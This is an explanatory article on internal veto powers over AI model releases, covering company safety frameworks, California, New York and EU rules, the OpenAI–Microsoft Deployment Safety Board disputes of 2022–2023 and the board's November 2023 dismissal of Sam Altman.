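# Internal veto powers over AI model releases: how they are held, used and eroded

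## What an internal veto is and who holds one

An internal veto is the power of a person or body inside a company to stop or delay a release against the wishes of those who want to ship it. In the AI industry, the release is a model, the trained program behind a chatbot or coding agent, and those who want to ship it usually include the chief executive. A few companies have given others a say. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses new models and makes recommendations to management, and a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can halt a release. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and a body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects most of the company's board.

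The case for an internal veto is that the people who gain from a launch are badly placed to judge whether it is safe. Companies usually describe their arrangements in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards required at each level of capability. Many of the reviewers in these frameworks have no veto. Their review is advisory, and management may reject their recommendation.

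### From training to launch

A release starts with training, the long computing run that produces the model. Testers then measure what the model can do, especially whether it can do anything on the company's list of dangers, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. If it can, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. More testers attack those safeguards to see whether they hold. The results go to internal reviewers, and somebody decides whether to release the model. If the answer is yes, the company launches it, often to selected customers first.

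OpenAI reports the results in two documents, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report covers what the company plans to do about it. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which makes a recommendation before OpenAI's leadership decides. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a similar pair of reports but sent them to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decided together.

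A reviewer can step in at any point in this sequence, but later objections are more disruptive. If a reviewer objects before training, the company loses only a plan. During the capability tests, a reviewer can argue that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out what the model can do, and addressing that takes some days of work. By the launch decision, the company has spent its computing budget and may have promised customers a date. After launch, the company can only withdraw the model, and if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), it can never recall the copies.

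A company's own staff can use a model for weeks before any outsider does. A reviewer who first sees the model at the launch decision is too late to address any risks from this internal deployment.

### Five strengths of authority

Suppose testers get past a new model's cyberattack filter in 30 of 100 tries. The launch is on Thursday and the reviewers think 30 is far too many. What happens next depends on the authority they hold, which might be any of these:

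1. Advice. The reviewers write that the filter is not good enough. Management can still launch on Thursday.
2. A demand for more data. The reviewers can make the team run another thousand attempts and hand over the results.
3. Delay. The reviewers can hold the launch for, say, two weeks, after which management may go ahead with the same filter.
4. Conditional approval. The launch may go ahead once fewer than 5 in 100 attempts get through, or until then only to fifty vetted customers.
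5. Outright block. The model stays inside the company until the reviewers change their minds.

Reviewers who can delay a launch, make its approval conditional or block it outright hold an internal veto, because they can hold back a launch that management wants. A demand for more data is in effect a power of delay if the launch has to wait for the results. Otherwise, the reviewers have only given better-informed advice.

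The power to delay a release can be useful, even though it looks weak beside the others on this list. In 1993 Estonia's president, Lennart Meri, sent a law on aliens back to parliament, which could have passed it again by a simple majority. He proposed changes based on expert opinions on European law, and parliament amended the law. A two-week delay similarly gives someone reviewing an AI model time to run more tests and talk to the board, and gives other staff a chance to hear about the problem.

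The strength of each of these powers depends on the rules around it, and two rules matter most. One concerns the override, a decision by a higher authority to go ahead despite a reviewer's objection. Nearly every reviewer inside a company can be overridden, since a board can normally overrule anyone who works for it. A block's strength therefore depends on how difficult or risky an override is for the person who makes it. If the chief executive can override a block simply by launching, the block is little more than advice. If the chief executive needs a board vote and has to give written reasons, the block will probably hold unless leadership is confident enough to defend the launch on the record.

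The other is the default rule, which determines whether a release goes ahead or waits when the reviewer says nothing. The United States Constitution contains both versions. A bill that the president leaves unsigned for ten days becomes law if Congress is in session, but dies if Congress has adjourned in the meantime. For an AI company, the default rule matters when reviewers are short of time. Suppose a company plans 20 launches in a year and its reviewers can examine 12 properly. If silence counts as approval, the other 8 models launch with no real review, and nobody has to overrule a reviewer. If a release needs explicit approval, those 8 wait, and managers have a reason to hire more reviewers or look for a way around the ones they have.

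### What twelve companies have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how much of this companies commit to in writing. In December 2025 they published scores for the frameworks of the twelve companies that had released one after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0 means no mention and 90 means comprehensive detail. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

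On board oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or below. On oversight by a body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for the LTBT, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the other ten scored zero. On having a senior officer dedicated to risk, Anthropic scored 75% for its RSO, three companies scored 25% for something similar, and the other eight scored zero.

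So most of the twelve had not written down anyone, at board level or beyond, with the job of checking management's decision to launch. Where a framework did name somebody, the roles differed a lot:

| Company | Who | Role on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee | Makes the final decision |
| OpenAI | SSC | Can reverse leadership's decision or order a different course |
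| OpenAI | SAG | Recommends; leadership decides, and can do so without it |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Chief executive and RSO | Decide together |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Board and LTBT | Receive the reports |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | A governance board of four senior staff | Receives test results; may advise and challenge management |
| Amazon | Three senior recipients, including the chief security officer | Receive a report when a model crosses a danger threshold |

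Naver's and OpenAI's frameworks both scored 90%, but they differ in what happens if the board does nothing. Naver's gives the board the final decision, so on paper a model cannot be released until the board approves it. OpenAI's lets leadership decide and the board step in afterwards, so a release goes ahead unless the board intervenes. The scoring did not account for this difference, which could easily matter more than anything the criterion did measure.

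The scores have other limits as a measure of power, some of which Stelling and colleagues state. They assessed only published frameworks and did not try to judge whether the processes described there work, so a company's score can be higher or lower than its actual practice deserves. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The low scores are still informative, because a reviewer who appears in no public document will struggle to prove to outsiders that management bypassed them.

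Some of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from May 2025. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic published its reasons at length. Google DeepMind and xAI had revised their frameworks during the scoring, and Stelling and colleagues found no comparable explanation from either. An earlier Google DeepMind framework named three councils that could have a role in governance, including an AGI Safety Council. The next version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", which gives outsiders less information about who can block a release. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several statements about its own actions.

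### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now touch on how companies decide to release a model. None of them gives an internal body a veto.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10^26 computing operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance practices that ensure this happens. The law doesn't specify who does the review or what happens if they object. A company could satisfy these clauses by giving the review to an advisory group, a board committee, or the chief executive alone.

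SB 53 indirectly gives legal force to a real veto that a company writes into its own framework. If the company then ignores the veto, the state's attorney general, who alone can sue, can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failure to comply with the framework. This gives some weight, though not much, to published commitments such as the compliance document OpenAI wrote for SB 53. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The company can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so management can remove a veto that exists only there. A careful lawyer might advise against writing one down at all.

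SB 53 does more to protect individual reviewers. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report, on reasonable grounds, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them with officers and directors at least quarterly. A reviewer who is overruled can therefore escalate the concern with some protection, though a quarterly report may reach the directors well after the model has launched.

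As passed in 2025, New York's RAISE Act came a little closer to naming someone, since it required companies to designate senior compliance personnel in a safety protocol, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the protocol with a framework modeled on California's. In the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the clauses on reviewing assessments before deployment and on internal governance match California's almost word for word. Repeat violations carry higher penalties, up to $3 million each. The company must give the state the names of three contacts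 to answer inquiries, but the act gives them no power over a launch.

The European Union's rules come closest to regulating the decision itself. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose models a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to set criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether a model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to continue developing, selling or using it. They also commit to define responsibilities for risk "across all levels of the organisation" and to give the people responsible adequate resources. Before putting a model on the market, they send the AI Office a report on it, so someone outside the company sees the reasoning. But the commitment to decide falls on the company as a whole, and none of the chapter's ten commitments gives any particular person inside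 it the power to overrule the others. Signing is also voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* points out.

### Why counting vetoes tells you little

If neither the frameworks nor the laws settle how much power a reviewer has, counting how often the reviewer said no will not settle it either. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Two hypothetical companies each prepare 20 releases, 4 of them unsafe. At the first company, engineers know the review body will block a bad model, so they bring problems to it early and fix 3 of the 4 unsafe releases before the formal vote. The body misses the last one and approves all 20. At the second company, the review body is powerless. Nobody fixes anything because of it, and it also approves all 20 because it sees no point in objecting. Both bodies have recorded zero vetoes, although only the first made its company's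 releases safer.

At a third hypothetical company, the review body can block a launch, but engineers ignore it until the vote. The body blocks two of the four unsafe releases and misses the other two.

| Review body | Unsafe releases fixed before the vote | Vetoes recorded | Unsafe models launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, consulted early | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Able to block, consulted late | 0 | 2 | 2 |
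| Powerless | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A count of vetoes does not measure a body's power. The body with the most vetoes ranks second on safety, and the two bodies with identical records rank best and worst.

Better evidence would be changes made between the first draft of a release and the launch, such as added safeguards, altered dates or narrower access. But the engineers might have found the same problems unprompted, so the evidence would also need to show that the reviewer asked for the change and that the team had been ready to ship without it. Records like that rarely leave a company unless a court or a journalist obtains them. The most informative cases are therefore open conflicts, where the reviewer objected, management wanted to go ahead anyway, and one of them gave way.

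### Two arguments against giving a reviewer a veto

Even someone who wants safer releases might hesitate to give reviewers a veto, partly because it can affect whom the company appoints. Executives who tolerate a sharp critic as an adviser may want someone more accommodating once that person can stop a launch. The choice may then be between a mild reviewer who has a veto and a better reviewer who has none.

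A mild appointee who recognises only one of the four unsafe releases, and vetoes it, stops one. An expert who recognises all four and persuades management half the time stops two. In this example, the expert stops more unsafe releases than the appointee as long as they persuade management more than one time in four.

The last condition is the weak point, because management's willingness to listen varies. It is likely to be lowest when a delay would hurt the company most, such as when a competitor is about to launch, and those may well be the releases where the reviewer's objection matters most. The argument also depends on the people who want to ship choosing the reviewer. A company can give that choice to somebody else, or it can have the expert advise a separate body that holds the veto.

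*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that review without the power to block can do harm, because the paperwork lets everyone feel they have dealt with the problem. The paper is about the military use of AI research, but the same mechanism would apply to a launch review. In its small model, responsibility runs through a chain of *n* people, and the share of it that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n, where α is the chance that each further person cooperates. With the default values of α = 0.95 and six people, that share is about 0.13. Competition also pushes voluntary restraint down to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the two are multiplied, even a perfectly thorough ethics review prevents only about 2% of the harm in the model.

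A veto does far better in this model, but only because the model sets enforcement at 1 whenever a veto exists. The appointments argument is a reason to doubt that assumption, since a veto holder who never sees a problem will never use the veto. The model is still useful for showing how quickly good advice can lose its effect when many people have to act on it and each has a reason not to.

The second worry is that the veto will be overused. When vetoes are rare, colleagues, directors and perhaps the public notice each one, and people with private doubts learn that others share them. If the reviewer blocks something every month, managers come to treat the block as a routine step, plan around it, and eventually ask whether the company needs it. An extreme example from politics is the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, where any single member of parliament could void a bill along with everything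 else passed in that session. Members did so more and more often, and by the eighteenth century the legislature could hardly function.

But a veto also weakens when it goes unused. British monarchs still have the formal right to refuse assent to a law, but none has done so since 1708, and a refusal today would more likely cause a constitutional crisis than stop the law. A reviewer who saves the veto for a grave enough case may find that nobody takes it seriously by then. The reason for a high number of vetoes also matters. In the example above, the late-consulted body recorded two vetoes because engineers kept bringing it unsafe models, and fewer vetoes would have meant more unsafe launches.

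Sahoo and colleagues propose tying the veto to thresholds fixed in advance, with a collective decision and a right of appeal. That would limit overuse without asking reviewers to hold back when a threshold is crossed. Reviewers can also do most of their everyday work by setting conditions and demanding data, which burdens management less than a block and so gives it less reason to want to remove the veto.

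## The OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI and Microsoft shared an early internal veto over AI models. Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019. It supplies the computers on which OpenAI develops its models and builds those models into its own products, so either company can release the same model to the public. In 2021 they set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint process for reviewing new models before release.

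Three disputes about the DSB's authority have since become public. In each case, someone bypassed the DSB rather than overruling it.

### What the DSB could do on paper

Microsoft described the DSB process in October 2023, when the British government asked AI companies about their safety policies. According to Microsoft (2023), the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was due for review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff prepared detailed records for the DSB showing how they had found, measured and reduced the model's risks. These could include the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft wrote that it had used the process on several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Microsoft also ran its own second review of each product, because it could add more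 safeguards at that stage.

The default rule was strong on paper, since a model above the threshold was supposed to wait for its review. But Microsoft did not name the DSB's members, so outsiders could not tell how many seats each company held or whether any member had no stake in the launch. Microsoft also did not explain who decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and it mentioned no penalty for releasing a model without review.

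The quality of the reviews is also unclear. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, later said in a deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. According to Lopatto, who live-blogged the deposition for the Verge, Toner explained that making AI models is more like alchemy than chemistry, with no clear-cut way to test for safety. A DSB approval in 2022 was therefore probably weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

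### Where the accounts come from

Most of what outsiders know about the board comes from a magazine investigation and a trial that took place within weeks of each other. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) explains that Farrow and Marantz drew partly on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The reporters' sources were not under oath, and some were anonymous.

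The trial was Musk v. Altman, which began the same month in a federal court in Oakland. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, xAI, had sued in 2024. He accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts. OpenAI said Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The witnesses testified under penalty of perjury, which is a reason to give their evidence more weight. But they answered only what lawyers asked them, and Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI's leaders were untrustworthy. The jury also heard from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee that OpenAI set up later.

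Before either of these, the journalist Keach Hagey reported two of the three disputes in *The Optimist*, a 2025 book on Altman, so Musk's lawyers cannot have invented those two for the trial.

### The Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

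Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had recently left OpenAI, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, in a report that the NZ Herald republished. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. By his account, the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely. His account was second-hand, and he was by then a public critic of OpenAI.

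Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, telling the newspaper that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The mention of a predecessor is puzzling, because eight months earlier Microsoft had dated the DSB's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed. Perhaps the board had changed its name or form in between.

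After the New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If that is right, Kokotajlo's main claim about the model was correct and Microsoft's earlier public denial was wrong.

Madhyamam's summary of the investigation adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. This fits a June 2023 article, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, in which Warren relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. So OpenAI seems to have objected, but only as an adviser that Microsoft could overrule. An objection from the DSB should have counted for more, but the DSB could not object to a model that nobody had submitted.

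OpenAI's directors heard about the test by chance. Tasha McCauley, an independent director, was leaving a board meeting when an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent many hours briefing her and the other directors without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes this passage from the New Yorker, along with a remark by Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored".

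What Altman knew that day is less clear. Madhyamam writes that nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, which could mean that Altman had nothing to report. But by the day of the meeting at least one employee knew, and thought it serious enough to raise with a director. Farrow and Marantz treat Altman's silence as an omission. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Altman answers several other accusations, often by saying that he did not remember the conversation or remembered it differently, but he does not answer the one about India. OpenAI replied to Kokotajlo in general terms in 2024, when its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

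Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified about the test at the trial as a witness for Musk. TechCrunch reported that she did not think the model itself posed much risk. She thought the precedent mattered because OpenAI would need safety processes that people reliably followed once its models became more powerful.

The incident apparently did little harm. The best reason to care about it seems to be that a company has to build the habit of submitting models for review while they are still fairly weak, when skipping a review usually turns out fine. Each time a skipped review causes no trouble, people see the next one as a bit more of a formality.

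Campbell conceded under cross-examination that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, according to a press report carried by Sarkari Forms. This weakens Musk's claim to be the defender of AI safety, but it is not evidence about whether Microsoft skipped the review in India.

### The GPT-4 features

In December 2022, a few months before the launch of GPT-4, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had already approved several of the model's planned features. Toner asked to see the documents, which did not support his claim because the DSB had not approved all of those features.

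This account rests mainly on journalism. Hagey's book reported the episode first, and The New Yorker reported it again a year later. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises the book's finding as a misrepresentation of safety approvals for GPT-4 enhancements. The documents would show what the DSB had approved, but not why Altman got it wrong. He might have lied, mistaken the approval of one feature for the approval of all of them, or repeated what a subordinate had told him. An honest mistake is plausible if the review process was as informal as Toner described.

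Either way, the directors could act on a missing approval only if they knew it was missing, and their information came through the chief executive, who wanted to launch. McCauley made a similar point in her deposition, parts of which Musk's lawyers played to the jury. She testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom.

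The DSB did better here than it had in India. It had reviewed at least some of what OpenAI wanted to launch and had left records that a director could check. Toner also made her request before the launch, when the directors could still insist on the missing approvals. But this depended on Toner thinking to ask. If she had accepted Altman's word, as directors normally accept a chief executive's word on operational matters, the features might well have launched without approval.

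### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The third dispute took place in 2023, when Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was preparing to launch a new model. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4. In a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had determined that the model did not need to go through the DSB.

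Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to a Verge report mirrored by techyes. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). When a lawyer then asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", which Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) also reports.

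This dispute has the best evidence of the three. Murati testified under oath about two conversations she had taken part in, and she had the authority and technical knowledge to understand what the DSB was for. Her testimony establishes that the two men's accounts differed, but not what Altman believed when he spoke to her. He may have misheard a lawyer, or taken a casual remark for a formal opinion. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", by which she seems to have meant that he undermined her in a hard job. That is a narrower complaint than accusing him of trying to release a dangerous model.

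Axios reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility when he took the stand. Altman defended his honesty in general terms, but neither Axios nor Dupré reports a specific answer from him about the exemption.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. The DSB reportedly reviewed the model after Murati had spoken to Kwon. But Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo put this claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Molo would prove the claim, so the exchange is not evidence that the review never took place.

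Altman's reported claim that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt from review could have been made in good faith. Under the process Microsoft described, a review depended on a capability threshold, and a cheaper version of a model the DSB had already reviewed arguably did not cross a new one. The problem was that the DSB did not decide whether the exemption applied. Courts generally decide for themselves whether a case falls within their jurisdiction, and a DSB with the same power would have ruled on the exemption after seeing the legal department's opinion. Instead, Murati reportedly heard by word of mouth that no review was needed, from Altman, who had an interest in releasing the model.

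### Avoiding a veto without overruling it

| Dispute | How the DSB lost its say | What exposed it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Microsoft did not submit the model | An employee's tip to McCauley | Kokotajlo's account, the New Yorker, Campbell's testimony |
| GPT-4 features, December 2022 | Altman reported approvals that the DSB had not given | Toner's request for documents | Hagey's book, the New Yorker |
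| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman said that lawyers had exempted the model | Murati's check with Kwon | Murati's testimony |

To override the DSB, somebody would have had to tell it that its objection did not count, and that person would have been responsible for the decision if the model caused harm. Going around the DSB meant that nobody at Microsoft had to defend a refusal to wait, because the DSB did not know there was anything to wait for.

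This suggests that making a veto harder to override does not always make it stronger. Suppose that openly overriding the reviewer would harm a manager by an amount *c*, through arguments, delay and damage to reputation. Avoiding the reviewer would harm the manager by *d* if somebody found out, which happens with probability *p*. A manager who cares only about these harms will avoid the reviewer whenever *p* × *d* is less than *c*. Raising *c*, for example by requiring a board vote and written reasons, makes overrides rarer, but some of the managers it deters will try to avoid the reviewer instead. To prevent that, the company has to raise *p* or *d* as well.

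In the India case, *d* seems to have been close to zero. Kokotajlo says the DSB found out and let the wider rollout go ahead. Shaw says a predecessor body reviewed and approved the early 2023 release, and the two may be describing the same decision. Either way, the reviewers could have delayed that release until Microsoft explained what had happened in India, and there is no sign that they did. OpenAI was also badly placed to punish Microsoft, which supplied its computing power and invested $10 billion in it in 2023.

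Each of the three discoveries depended on one person deciding to speak up or to ask, so other cases probably stayed hidden. If *p*, the fraction of such evasions that come to light, is one half, there should be about three unreported cases alongside the three known ones. The true fraction could be much higher or lower, and the people who know have little reason to help outsiders estimate it.

Timing also mattered: Toner and Murati asked their questions before the launches, when they could still change what OpenAI did, while the employee who approached McCauley could only report something Microsoft had already done. An anonymous reporting channel of the kind California now requires might have alerted the directors to the India test sooner.

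Some fairly routine changes would have closed most of these routes. The companies could have set up their servers to block outside users' access to any model without an approval on file, although this would have worked only if Microsoft had accepted the same block on its own servers. The DSB could have sent its decisions straight to OpenAI's directors, who would then not have needed Altman's summary. A lawyer who thought a model was exempt could have said so in writing and copied the DSB.

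The DSB appears to have had some power despite these disputes. Microsoft's list of reviewed models suggests that the process ran as intended in other cases. Murati's behaviour is also evidence, because she was a senior executive with a launch to prepare and could have accepted the exemption if she had thought the DSB a formality. Kokotajlo was more pessimistic, telling the Times that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. Both could be true if the DSB's approval mattered to people who already took it seriously, but the board could do little about anyone else.

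That left enforcement to OpenAI's directors. They had no authority over Microsoft, and their strongest sanction against Altman was to dismiss him, which they did in November 2023.

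## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

Four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday night he had his job back. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but their decision failed because nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave over it and Microsoft offered to hire them.

### What the board could do about a release

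OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit governed. Microsoft invested in the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits humanity. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she had understood the organisation to be "structured to resist pressure from investors".

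This gave the directors a lot of power over the company but no easy way to stop a release. Schizer, the nonprofit expert Musk's side hired, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who run the organisation and does not run it itself. One of its main jobs is to choose the chief executive, and it may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. OpenAI's board did not yet have a committee that could hold back a single model. Directors who objected to a release had to instruct Altman to stop it, or replace him with somebody who would.

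After the DSB disputes, the directors no longer trusted Altman to keep them informed, so giving him an instruction was much less useful. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner had even learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. The directors could still dismiss Altman, but that was out of proportion to most disputes over a release. It put the whole company at risk, whereas holding back GPT-4 Turbo for a fortnight would only have caused a short delay.

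Dismissing Altman had only recently become possible. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said that he had considered it for at least a year, but had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several departures in 2023 left six directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

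### From Thursday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Altman on a video call the next day. Their public announcement described him as "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as board chair, and he quit the company that evening. He wrote in a statement that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*).

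Over the weekend, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. The directors considered alternatives, including a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified that the talks were extremely brief and ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, apparently told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name to it. Her text messages show that she had also tried to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

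By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. OpenAI's staff sent the directors a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Within days more than 750 employees had signed, out of a staff that press reports at the time put at about 770.

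Late on Tuesday the two sides settled, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two newcomers joined: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman testified that he came back at the board's invitation, although his conditions included replacing the directors who had dismissed him, according to California Insider. As concessions to the old board, Altman did not immediately get his board seat back and accepted an outside investigation of the affair.

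Microsoft also gave its views on who the new directors should be. *'Strong, strong no'* (Bishop, 2026) describes a text thread in which Nadella, Altman and two other Microsoft executives discussed candidates. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud. OpenAI's largest investor was therefore helping to vet a board that was supposed to be able to resist investors.

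### Why the decision did not hold

Money is the most obvious explanation. Press reports at the time described a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. One employee, Josh Achiam, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI's valuation had by then risen to $852 billion, but the same fraction of the company would still have been worth about $5 million in 2023.

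The testimony does little to confirm this explanation, though. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been worried about his equity that weekend. His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he had more to lose than almost anyone. But he is only one signatory, and people who signed for the money would be unlikely to say so under oath. Money probably mattered to many of them, but nobody knows how much.

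Loyalty to Altman played a part. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of his return, though Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. But not everyone who signed trusted Altman. Murati signed although she thought he was "creating chaos" and at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever signed weeks after sending the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Campbell, the safety researcher, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

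Others blame the board for not giving its reasons. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Nadella called the firing "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about it, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. This explanation fits Nadella better than Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and texted him that weekend that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Toner complained in her testimony that Murati would not tell her team how much Murati's own conversations with the board had contributed to the firing.

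Most employees knew far less than Murati. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say, "There's been an evil coup." Staff were hearing this vivid story from two founders they worked with, while directors few of them knew had given them only a vague sentence. That alone might have turned many of them against the board.

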